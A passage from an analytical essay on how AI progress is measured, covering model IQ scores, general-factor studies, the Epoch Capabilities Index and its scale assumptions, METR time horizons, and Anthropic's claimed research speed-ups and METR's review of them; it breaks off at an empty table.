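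If every question becomes easier by the same amount, researchers can't detect the problem from the answers alone, because a more able model taking the original test would give the same results. If the change varies between questions, they can detect it by checking whether the questions that people find hardest are also hardest for models. They can also change how they present a question and see whether people and models respond alike.

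TrackingAI has in effect run the second kind of check by giving several models the same puzzles both in words and as pictures. Ekonomim's *En akıllı yapay zeka hangisi?* (2026) lists the April 2026 scores.

| Model | In words | As pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 Expert Mode | 145 | 133 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 141 | 132 |
| GPT-5.3 | 136 | 109 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 133 | 139 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 130 | 82 |
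| Llama 4 Maverick | 110 | 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 106 | 94 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 73 | 145 |

Claude Opus 4.6 ranks in the top 2 or 3% of people when the puzzles are described in words, and in the bottom 12% when they are shown as pictures. GPT-5.4 Pro's score of 73 with words corresponds to about nine right answers, three more than guessing would give on average. The model solves nearly every puzzle from the pictures, so it seems unlikely that it can't follow a description, and a technical fault in the test may explain the low score. But the other models mostly score higher with words than with pictures, and the gaps are too large to ignore.

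Testing models on the pictures gives a fairer comparison with people than testing them on written descriptions, because Mensa Norway's human test-takers saw pictures and had to notice which features of the shapes mattered as part of the task. A model given a description that lists a circle, its shading and the position of a dot can skip some of that step. Models also don't have the test's 25-minute time limit.

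Psychologists at Google found an equally uneven profile when they gave models tasks from the Wechsler test, a clinical test (Galatzer-Levy and colleagues, *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*, 2024). The models scored at or above the 98th percentile of people in verbal comprehension, equivalent to an IQ of at least 131. Models that could process images scored between the 0.1st and 10th percentiles in visual reasoning, equivalent to IQs of about 54 to 81. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026) compares successive generations of models with human norms in the same way.

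The choice of test can even remove the upward trend. ChatGPT's verbal IQ score was already so high in early 2023 that later models had almost no room to improve on it. A psychologist gave ChatGPT the verbal part of the Wechsler test and described the results in Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here's What I Discovered*. ChatGPT reached the maximum on some subtests and had a verbal IQ of 155, higher than any model in TrackingAI's table three years later.

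Some researchers have altered the questions to find the cause of such differences. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used letter puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does ijk change to?" They then shuffled the alphabet and told the test-takers its new order. People still did well, but the scores of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell sharply. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which these models did badly, and that GPT-4 could solve the puzzles when it could run code.

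Both sides may be partly right, and newer models would probably do better. But Webb's explanation implies that the puzzles lack measurement invariance. If a question tests analogy in people but counting in a model, their scores don't measure the same thing.

*Do Personality Tests Generalize to Large Language Models?* (Dorner, Sühr and colleagues, 2023) formally compares models' answers on personality tests with people's. The models often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted, and their answers didn't separate into the five traits that psychologists find in people. This is a good reason not to assume that human norms for puzzle tests apply to models, though it doesn't establish that those tests fail in the same way.

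### A general factor across models

IQ tests are useful partly because people who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others, a pattern that psychologists summarise as a general factor, called g. If models show a similar pattern, their scores on shape puzzles give some evidence about abilities that the puzzles don't test.

Several studies have found a general factor in language models' test scores. Ilić (2023), in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, analysed 1,232 models from one public leaderboard and 88 from another, and found a single factor that explained 85% of the variation. Ilić and Gignac (2024) studied 591 models on 12 tests chosen to resemble parts of human intelligence tests. They also found a strong general factor, along with a narrower one for knowledge and reading. Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the Structure of Language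 Model Capabilities*, analysed only 29 models, but on 27 tasks, and found that three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) described the results better than one.

The large samples contain less independent evidence than their size suggests, because public leaderboards list many modified versions of the same few base models, and two entries may differ very little. The models also vary greatly in size and training. In a sample of schoolchildren aged 5 to 18, reading, arithmetic and running speed would all be correlated, mainly because older children are better at all three. Similarly, a bigger model trained on more data can be better at most things without having anything like human g. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence or accumulated knowledge and skill.

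The cause hardly matters for a rough ranking of models. If one model scores 136 on TrackingAI's offline test and another scores 97, the first is very likely better at mathematics and programming too. Models have also become much better at finding rules in unfamiliar patterns, including patterns in pictures, which critics had long considered a weakness of language models. In April 2025 OpenAI's o1 Pro scored only 86 on the picture version of the public test, and a year later GPT-5.4 Pro scored at least 145. But a factor estimated from differences between models can't show that a model with an IQ of 136 resembles a person with the same score.

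### What an IQ predicts in people

Even for people, IQ predicts job performance less well than many reports about AI imply. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put the correlation between general cognitive ability and job performance at 0.51, and psychologists relied on that figure for decades. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) concluded that earlier researchers had overcorrected for the fact that employers hire only some applicants, and estimated the correlation at 0.31.

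A correlation of 0.31 between IQ and job performance means that IQ accounts for about 10% of the variation in performance (0.31² ≈ 0.1). Someone with an IQ of 136 is 2.4 standard deviations above the mean and scores higher than 99% of people. Their expected job performance is 2.4 × 0.31, or 0.74, standard deviations above the mean, which is about the 77th percentile.

Other psychologists dispute the new correction and think the true correlation is higher. A later analysis by Sackett and colleagues, limited to studies from this century, found an even lower correlation of 0.22. IQ is useful to an employer at any of these values, because even a modest correlation helps them choose among many applicants.

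The correlation was also measured in people, who share abilities that IQ tests don't need to check. An employer can assume that a new employee with an IQ of 136 can remember last week's meeting, read a clock and learn the job over several months, but can't assume any of this about a model with the same score.

### *A Definition of AGI* and its ten abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues tried to include such abilities in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their ten abilities come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from decades of human test results. Each ability is worth up to 10% of the total score.

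| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

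This score avoids two of the problems with an IQ. A model can't make up for a missing ability by being superhuman at another, because each ability contributes at most 10%. The scale also ends at 100%, so nobody can extend it to a number with no human meaning. But the equal weights are a choice, and a list based on human abilities may leave out one that psychologists never needed to test because everyone has it.

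The total score can still mislead a forecaster. It rose by 30 points in the 29 months between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-5, and a straight line through the two scores reaches 100% in early 2029. But both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience, so past results give no basis for forecasting that this part of the score will reach the 10% needed for a perfect total by then.

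Hendrycks and colleagues warn against relying on the total score because an AI could score 90% overall and zero on memory storage, a condition they compare to amnesia. They also note that developers can partly hide this gap by letting a model process very long texts at once. The model can then use its notes on a project as long as they fit, but it won't retain what they contained once they are removed.

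## The Epoch Capabilities Index and the problem of the scale

Any single test soon becomes too easy for the best models, as TrackingAI's 35 puzzles did. Epoch AI therefore combines the results of dozens of benchmarks into one score with no maximum, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The highest score rose from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 162 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and the rise was much faster after the spring of 2024. The index ranks models well, but it is much harder to establish that ten points near the top represent as much progress as ten near the bottom. Most claims about the speed of progress depend on that assumption.

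### How Epoch joins the benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published the method. Google DeepMind funded the work, and two of the five authors work there. They adapted item response theory by treating a whole benchmark as one question with partial credit:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model scores 50% when C equals D. The fitting program looks for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores.

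The slope determines how much a small gain in capability changes the score. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, a model's capability must rise about 35 points for its score to go from 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, it must rise 13. A steep benchmark therefore separates similar models well but saturates quickly.

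An invented example shows how benchmarks can link models that share no useful test. Suppose an easy benchmark and a hard one both have a slope of 0.2. An old model scores 50% on the easy benchmark and almost nothing on the hard one. A middle model scores 88% and 12%, and a new model scores nearly 100% and 50%. At this slope, the middle model's scores put its capability 10 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 10 points below the hard one's, so the hard benchmark is 20 points harder. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, so the new model is also 20 points more capable than the old one.

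Real data are patchier. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations. They did not give the fitting program release dates or training compute, so they did not build a trend over time into the scores.

As in any item response model, the zero is arbitrary. The size of a point is also arbitrary, because doubling every C and D while halving every α changes none of the predicted scores. Epoch sets both by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In the original paper's units, they score 1.81 and 2.65, so one original unit equals about 24 ECI points. GPT-5 is 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the published scale and 46% higher on the original one, so neither percentage is meaningful.

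### The record since GPT-4

Epoch AI's data up to 1 September 2026 give these scores for some of the models that set records. The two anchor models have no interval because Epoch fixes their scores.

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 121–130 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.6 | 123–129 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 141–144 |
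| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | – |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153–157 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159–165 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159–166 |

Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the record scores, and the fit was best with the break between them in April 2024. The slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 original units a year, or from about 8 to 16 ECI points. Epoch's September analysis separates the models by type instead. Scores rose by 14 points a year for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step, and by 6 for the others. A recent rate of about 15 points a year fits both analyses.

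Epoch links the faster growth to reasoning models, the first of which came out in September 2024. But its table suggests that non-reasoning models were already improving faster by then. Their record score rose by only 1.4 points in the 13 months before April 2024, then by 10 points between April 2024 and the release of GPT-4.5 in February 2025. GPT-4's score is uncertain. If it were at the bottom of its interval, the earlier rate would be about 6 points a year instead of little more than 1, but still lower than the later rate.

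The statistical test for a break is weak evidence by itself. When Ho and colleagues ran it on simulated data with no acceleration, it detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. The speed-up in the real data was a factor of 1.95, just below their threshold of 2. Later records have stayed close to the faster trend line, which makes a false alarm less likely.

Epoch's line for reasoning models, extended to 12 November 2026, gives 168, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174. Zvi reports in *AI #195*, a newsletter from that month, that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the index. He gives no score, so his report can't be used to check the projection.

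### One set of results, two curves

The ECI chart looks like steady progress and METR's looks like an explosion, but they can describe the same results. Epoch AI estimated when it launched the index that a gain of five points roughly corresponds to a doubling of METR's time horizon. It doesn't specify the success rate, but the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so the rule should roughly hold for both. In symbols,

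H = H₀ · 2^((E − E₀)/5)

where E is a model's ECI, H is its horizon, and E₀ and H₀ are the values for a starting model. If E rises in a straight line, H rises exponentially. At 15 points a year there are three doublings a year, or one every four months. A model with an ECI of 150 and a three-hour horizon would have successors with 165 points and 24 hours after a year, and 180 points and 192 hours after two.

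Ho and colleagues fitted the relation themselves and got

horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

This gives 3.8 minutes for GPT-4 and 181 minutes for GPT-5, close to METR's 50% horizons, and implies that the horizon doubles every 4.5 ECI points. The table applies Epoch's five-point rule starting from GPT-5 and compares the results with METR's estimates.

| Model | ECI | Horizon by the five-point rule | METR's 50% horizon |
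|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 126.2 | 7 minutes | 4 minutes |
| o1 | 142.7 | 65 minutes | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | 3 hours | 5 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | 5 hours | 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 6 hours | 12 hours |

The rule is a rough guide, off by a factor of two for Opus 4.6. Between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 the horizon doubled about once every four points, and at that rate 15 points a year means a doubling every 3.2 months. METR's November figure of 3.6 months falls between the two. The Claude models have longer horizons than expected from their ECI, probably because METR's tasks are mostly software work. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models do better on a coding benchmark, and worse on one that uses images, than expected from their overall score.

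Benchmark scores can't show which curve is the true shape of progress. Define a new capability K = 2^(C/5) and a new difficulty B = 2^(D/5). Epoch's formula then becomes

score = K^s/(K^s + B^s), with s = 5α/ln 2

The second form predicts the same score as the first for every model on every benchmark, but C grows by a fixed amount each year, while K grows by a fixed multiple. METR's success curve already has the second form, with the horizon in place of K and the task length in place of B.

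The choice of scale affects how large errors look. Ho and colleagues extended their line to October 2028 and converted the result to a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30. These appear to be 168-hour weeks, so 17 of them would be well over a working year. They give the three-year rise as 1.65 original units in one place and 1.8 in another. The difference is less than four ECI points, or about three months of growth, but it multiplies the horizon by 1.7.

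### From Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6

Gregory Lewis, a contractor for the research organisation Forethought, argued on the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2026 that no measure of AI has meaningful intervals. In one example, he supposes that capability is proportional to the time horizon. METR's corrected 50% horizon is 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, which was released about ten weeks later. On that assumption, the upgrade would have added more capability (426 minutes) than all earlier progress in computing (293 minutes).

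Changing the units doesn't help. Suppose capability is m times the horizon plus a constant c. The constant disappears when one subtracts, and m cancels in the ratio:

(719m − 293m)/(293m − 0m) = 426/293 ≈ 1.45

On the ECI, the same upgrade was worth 5 points, compared with 24 between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5.

Lewis admits that this example may be unfair, because the estimate for Opus 4.6 was above the trend and very uncertain. At an 80% success rate, the upgrade is only 40% as large as all earlier progress combined. But any exponential trend eventually produces the same result, because each doubling adds as much as all the earlier growth. He calculates that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would be about 30 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

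He suspects that the exponential has more to do with people than with AI. A child may need minutes for a multiplication that an adult knows by heart, and the adult may need weeks for a problem that a mathematics student solves in an afternoon. If each equal step in difficulty multiplies the time people need, then each equal step in an AI's ability will multiply its horizon too. METR's results can be expressed as a horizon or as the share of tasks solved. Lewis finds that each additional 6% of METR's tasks solved corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon. An AI that solves 70% of the tasks therefore has a horizon about 32 times as long as one that solves 40%, though few people would call a programmer who solved 70% 32 times as good as a colleague who solved 40%.

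The example shows only that a doubled horizon doesn't mean doubled capability in general. The horizon is still a reasonable measure for someone who wants to know how much paid work an AI could take over, because employers pay for labour by the hour. Lewis grants that economic usefulness is the best case for taking the exponential at face value.

### Why a point on the ECI is an assumption too

Lewis argues that the size of an ECI point depends on the link function σ, which Epoch chose by convention, although the five-point gap between Opus 4.5 and 4.6 seems more sensible than the 426-minute one. Suppose a model rises from 50% to 75% on a benchmark, and its successor reaches 99%. The successor ranks highest under any of three common curves, but the relative size of the two gains differs. The second gain is 3.2 times the first with Epoch's logistic curve, 2.4 times with a curve based on the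 normal distribution, and 1.7 times with an asymmetric curve that statisticians also use.

Lewis considers this a fairly small problem for the overall chart. When he replaced each model's ECI with its rank, the ranks correlated with the original scores at 0.97. He objects more to the assumption that every benchmark follows the same curve apart from its position and slope. Without that assumption, the scores determine only the order of the models, and one could stretch any part of the scale.

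Other measures have the same problem. Their units are valid for what the test counts, but haven't been shown to measure the ability behind it. Ratings based on contests, such as chess ratings, can be put on a scale where doubling a player's rating doubles their odds of winning, but that ratio compares odds, not skill. The best chess programs practically never lose to a person, yet nobody concludes that they are infinitely better at chess. An AI's error in predicting text also has a true zero, but halving it doesn't make an AI twice as clever.

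### New benchmarks that follow the models

Lewis also argues that the acceleration in 2024 may come from the tests. Benchmark designers write questions that are hard for current models but might soon be solved. Around 2024 they produced many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models do best.

Suppose models gain 20 points a year in mathematics and coding and 5 in everything else, and both rates stay constant. An index that weights the two categories equally rises by 12.5 points a year. If new benchmarks raise the weight of mathematics and coding to 90%, the index rises by 18.5 points a year. That is almost 50% faster, even though models are improving in each category at the same rate as before.

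Lewis has some evidence for this. Benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, which is what he would expect if they suit the newer models unusually well. Progress on WeirdML, a single benchmark with a shallow slope, did not accelerate.

He sees a parallel in METR's suite, which combines a set of very short tasks with longer ones. Growth in time horizons sped up at about the time models had finished the short set, at around 25% of all tasks. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, steady improvement would look faster from then on. The accelerations in the ECI and in time horizons would then be the same artefact, so neither could confirm the other.

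Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive, and it is also consistent with a real acceleration. The steeper slopes may only mean that newer benchmarks contain questions of more similar difficulty, which Epoch's method is meant to account for. A single benchmark that shows no break is also weak evidence against an index built from about forty. A better test would be to run models from 2023 to 2026 on a fixed set of varied benchmarks and see whether the break remains.

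His argument is a good reason not to count the two accelerations as independent findings. But it compares growth before and after 2024, and doesn't imply that recent growth is slow. The leading models have been working on METR's longer tasks since then, and their horizons have still doubled every few months.

### "5,000 times more capable than GPT-4"

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) mistakes a horizon for a quantity of capability when it projects that by 2030 AI will have about 5,000 times the capability of GPT-4 and 200 times that of GPT-5. The projection is part of the paper's case that developing advanced AI in an economy built around growth makes it more dangerous.

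They start from the data of Kwa and colleagues and fit an exponential to the 80% time horizon, with a doubling time of about seven months. That is growth by a factor of 3.3 a year. A factor of 5,000 takes

log₂ 5,000 ≈ 12.3 doublings

or about 86 months, which leads from March 2023 to the spring of 2030. The arithmetic is right, and the doubling time is cautious, since horizons have recently doubled about twice as fast.

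The final step is invalid because a horizon 5,000 times as long doesn't imply an AI 5,000 times as capable. The data support a claim about the length of software tasks that an AI completes 80% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5, which came out three months after GPT-5, has an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, and 200 times that is 90 hours, or a little over two working weeks. An AI that could reliably do two-week programming tasks would matter a great deal, but the 5,000 figure doesn't measure how much.

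The same forecast gives very different multiples on other scales. At five ECI points per doubling, 12.3 doublings would add about 61 points and raise the record from 126 to about 188.

| Scale | GPT-4 | Forecast for 2030 | "Times more capable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon | 1 (reference) | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Original units of Ho and colleagues | 1.6 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| ECI | 126 | 188 | 1.5 |

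The last two multiples are as meaningless as the first, because those scales have no true zero. O'Neill and colleagues' projections imply that GPT-5 is 25 times as capable as GPT-4, but a box in the same paper cites scores from *A Definition of AGI* of 57% for GPT-5 and 27% for GPT-4, a ratio of about 2.

They warn that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks, but the problem with the unit would remain even if the trend covered every task in the economy. Their economic argument doesn't depend on the number, since the risks they describe would follow from any large increase in what AI can do.

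### What survives a change of scale

Rescaling the scores without changing their order doesn't affect the rankings or anything else that depends only on order and dates. GPT-5 came out in August 2025. GLM-5.1, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in April 2026, was the first Chinese model in Epoch's data to score higher, so the gap was about eight months. It would still be about eight months if Epoch squared every score or converted it to a time horizon. The main uncertainty is in the scores themselves, since GLM-5.1's interval runs from 149.3 to 152.0, which includes GPT-5's score of 150.

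A sudden change of speed also survives rescaling better than Lewis's argument about link functions might suggest. If f is any smooth rescaling, the growth rate of f(C) is f′(C) times the growth rate of C. At a break, f′(C) is the same just before and just after, so a doubling of speed is still a doubling on the new scale, and another smooth link function can't remove a sharp break in 2024. The break could be removed if the benchmarks changed at about the same level of capability, so Lewis's point about new tests is more serious. With so few record-setting models, a sharp break is also hard to tell from a gradual bend, which rescaling can straighten.

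An ECI point also has a definite meaning for benchmark results. As long as the logistic curve fits, a gain of five points multiplies a model's odds of success on ARC-AGI by almost three, and on WeirdML by 1.5, wherever on the scale the model starts. Lewis accepts that with a carefully chosen set of benchmarks with equal slopes, the gain could have the same effect on all of them, but he points out that it would still measure success at answering questions.

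Epoch itself describes absolute scores as meaningless on their own and warns that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to the index. Ho and colleagues write that it is unclear what a capability score of 3 means. They add that one number can't describe a model that is strong in coding and weak with images, that their benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight. Epoch also notes that developers can train models to do well on particular benchmarks. It goes beyond the evidence only in claiming that the scale is linear, so that a ten-point gain is in theory equally "impressive" anywhere on it.

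The most practical defence of the index is that it can predict measures that are not part of it. Ho and colleagues fitted the relation between capability and METR's horizons on about 60% of the models they had in common and checked it on the rest. The index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions, explained 75%, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. One mathematics benchmark reached 97%, but with only about ten models. A straight line drawn through the index's scores in September 2024 would also have predicted the next year's scores reasonably well, though slightly too low.

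A forecaster can use an index to predict outcomes even if its intervals aren't equal, by fitting a curve to past scores and outcomes, just as doctors used thermometers before physicists knew what temperature was. But the outcome has to be something people care about, and METR's time horizon comes from another test, with some of the same bias towards software and problems that a computer can mark.

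## Claims that AI makes work many times faster

Time has a true zero, so speed-ups seem to avoid the scale problem of intelligence scores. Anthropic and its staff have reported speed-ups of 4, 12 and 52 times for jobs of very different sizes. These numbers have risen quickly enough to suggest doubling times of a few months, but the 52-fold speed-up is for a single program, while the best estimate for the company's progress as a whole is about 2-fold.

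### From 3 times to 52 times in eleven months

The figure of 52 comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay of June 2026 on how AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic gives each new model the same test. The model receives some code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again, and the result must still pass the original correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. The doubling time is

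T = 11 × ln 2 / ln(52/3) ≈ 2.7 months

which is shorter than the 3.6 months reported for METR's time horizons in November. Extended at that rate, the speed-up would reach about 1,200 times in April 2027 and 26,000 times a year later.

The 52-times figure measures how much faster the finished program runs, not how much faster Claude works. For comparison, Anthropic says a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-times speedup. Someone with a month might get much further.

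Anthropic warns in a footnote that the multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and cautions against reading it as a real-world training speed-up. It reasonably considers the comparison between models more informative. If the starting code had been twice as fast and the models had produced the same final programs, the scores would have halved to 1.5 and 26, but the doubling time would still be 2.7 months.

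The room for improvement limits how long the trend can last. Suppose the starting code takes 520 seconds and the chip needs at least 5 seconds for the necessary calculations. Opus 4 would cut the time to 173 seconds and Mythos Preview to 10. One more doubling in speed would bring it to 5 seconds, 104 times faster than the starting code, and no further speedup would be possible. The code that Anthropic uses to train its large models probably has much less room for improvement, because engineers have already spent years optimising it.

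The time saved also grows much more slowly than the speedup. A program that runs 3 times faster saves 67% of the original time, and one that runs 52 times faster saves 98%, so further speedups can save only the remaining 2%.

### Amdahl's law

The same arithmetic applies to any job that AI speeds up only in part. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer would help less than people hoped, because some of the work can't be divided. If a share p of a job becomes s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

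S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

A researcher might spend 20 hours a week speeding up code and 20 hours choosing experiments and interpreting results. If AI does the coding 52 times faster, the coding takes 23 minutes. The week's work then takes 20.4 hours instead of 40, so the researcher is 1.96 times as fast.

| Share of the job that AI speeds up | Whole job if that part is 3 times faster | If it is 52 times faster | If it takes no time at all |
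|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.15 | 1.24 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.96 | 2 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 99% | 2.9 | 34 | 100 |

If AI speeds up half of a job, another year of the 2.7-month trend raises the overall speed-up only from 1.96 to 2.00. A forecast of research speed therefore depends mainly on p, the share of the work that AI speeds up, which Anthropic's coding test doesn't measure.

The share of the job that AI does can grow. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.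 The models' judgment seems to be improving, but they are still far from replacing the people who choose what to do next.

Faster work in one place can also create more work elsewhere. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck. Suppose an engineer used to spend four days a week writing code and one day checking it. If the engineer now produces eight times as much code each week and checks it just as carefully, checking a week's code takes eight days. The engineer has to check less thoroughly or hand some of the checking to AI. Anthropic now has an automated reviewer read every proposed change, and estimates that this tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website.

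### Eight times as much code

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality. In a personal note, Kwa (2026) tried to estimate what the eightfold increase means for a researcher's total output. Assuming that a line of code is as useful as before, he found that coding agents alone more than doubled output in every economic model he tried. He says others at METR disagree.

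A common textbook formula shows how such an estimate works. It sets research output equal to

C^a · O^(1 − a)

where C is the amount of code, O the amount of other work and a the weight of coding in the job. If C rises eightfold and O stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^a. That is 2 if coding counts for a third of the job and 2.8 if it counts for half. Amdahl's law gives only 1.8 for an eightfold speed-up of half a job. The textbook formula gives more because it lets researchers substitute cheap code for other work, for example by testing ten ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to test.

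The answer also depends on how wordy the code is. If Claude writes twice as many lines as a person would to do the same thing, the real increase is fourfold, and the two results fall to 1.6 and 2.

A real speed-up can have little value. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. If Claude did the work within the month, it was at least 48 times faster. But Anthropic presents it as work that would not otherwise have been done, so the company did not save four years of salary.

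### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes much closer to measuring the speed of a whole company. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. Zvi lists what METR saw, including staff surveys, test scores for unreleased models, and figures on training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic turned down a few of METR's requests. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

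In return, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

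METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR also considered the redacted evidence. It judges overall that the pace of progress has doubled on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

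Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model gave an earlier estimate of 1.7. METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October.

The result depends on how one analyses the scores. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 for different treatments of the benchmarks, and 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. The date of the break can matter even more. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes a calculation that Anthropic made when Mythos Preview was new. With the break at Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the break one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. The slope of 67.4 came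 from two models released two months apart, and later models have stayed much closer to the slope of 28.8.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively credits AI with about 80% of it. If that means 80% of the extra growth, Anthropic would have sped up to only about 1.2 times its old rate without AI. Most of the evidence for this share is redacted. The public evidence is staff interviews, early signs of AI doing research more independently, and the timing, since the scores began to rise faster around when Claude could write code by itself for hours. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, so the 80% applies only to the recent acceleration.

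The exact figure matters because Anthropic plans stronger security and monitoring once it reaches a threshold of two years of progress in one. In August it reported a speed-up of less than 2. According to Luisa Rodriguez of the 80,000 Hours podcast, METR got 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The scores can't distinguish 1.97 from 2, because the interval is as wide as 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it has crossed the threshold.

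### A steeper line or a single jump?

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that Anthropic's scores made a single leap in the spring of 2026 rather than starting to rise faster every year, a distinction that matters for forecasting. According to Rodriguez, Ord reasons that the Mythos models came from a much bigger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-off gain. After allowing for that gain, Ord finds progress only 1.4 times as fast as before.

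dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with both a jump at Mythos Preview and a change of slope. The new slope was 1.63 times the old one, or 1.69 times if it began ten weeks after the jump. A rough calculation supports a figure in this region. Mythos Preview scored about 8 points more than Opus 4.6, when the old rate would have added about 2.5 in the same two months. Taking the surplus of 5.5 points out of a year's gain of 29 leaves 23.5, which is 1.5 times the old rate.

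The table shows what each reading predicts for the following year, starting from an old rate of 15.5 points. The last column applies Epoch's rule that the time horizon doubles with every five points, though this rule may not hold exactly for Anthropic's index.

| Reading of the scores | Continuing rate, relative to the old one | Gain over the next year | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
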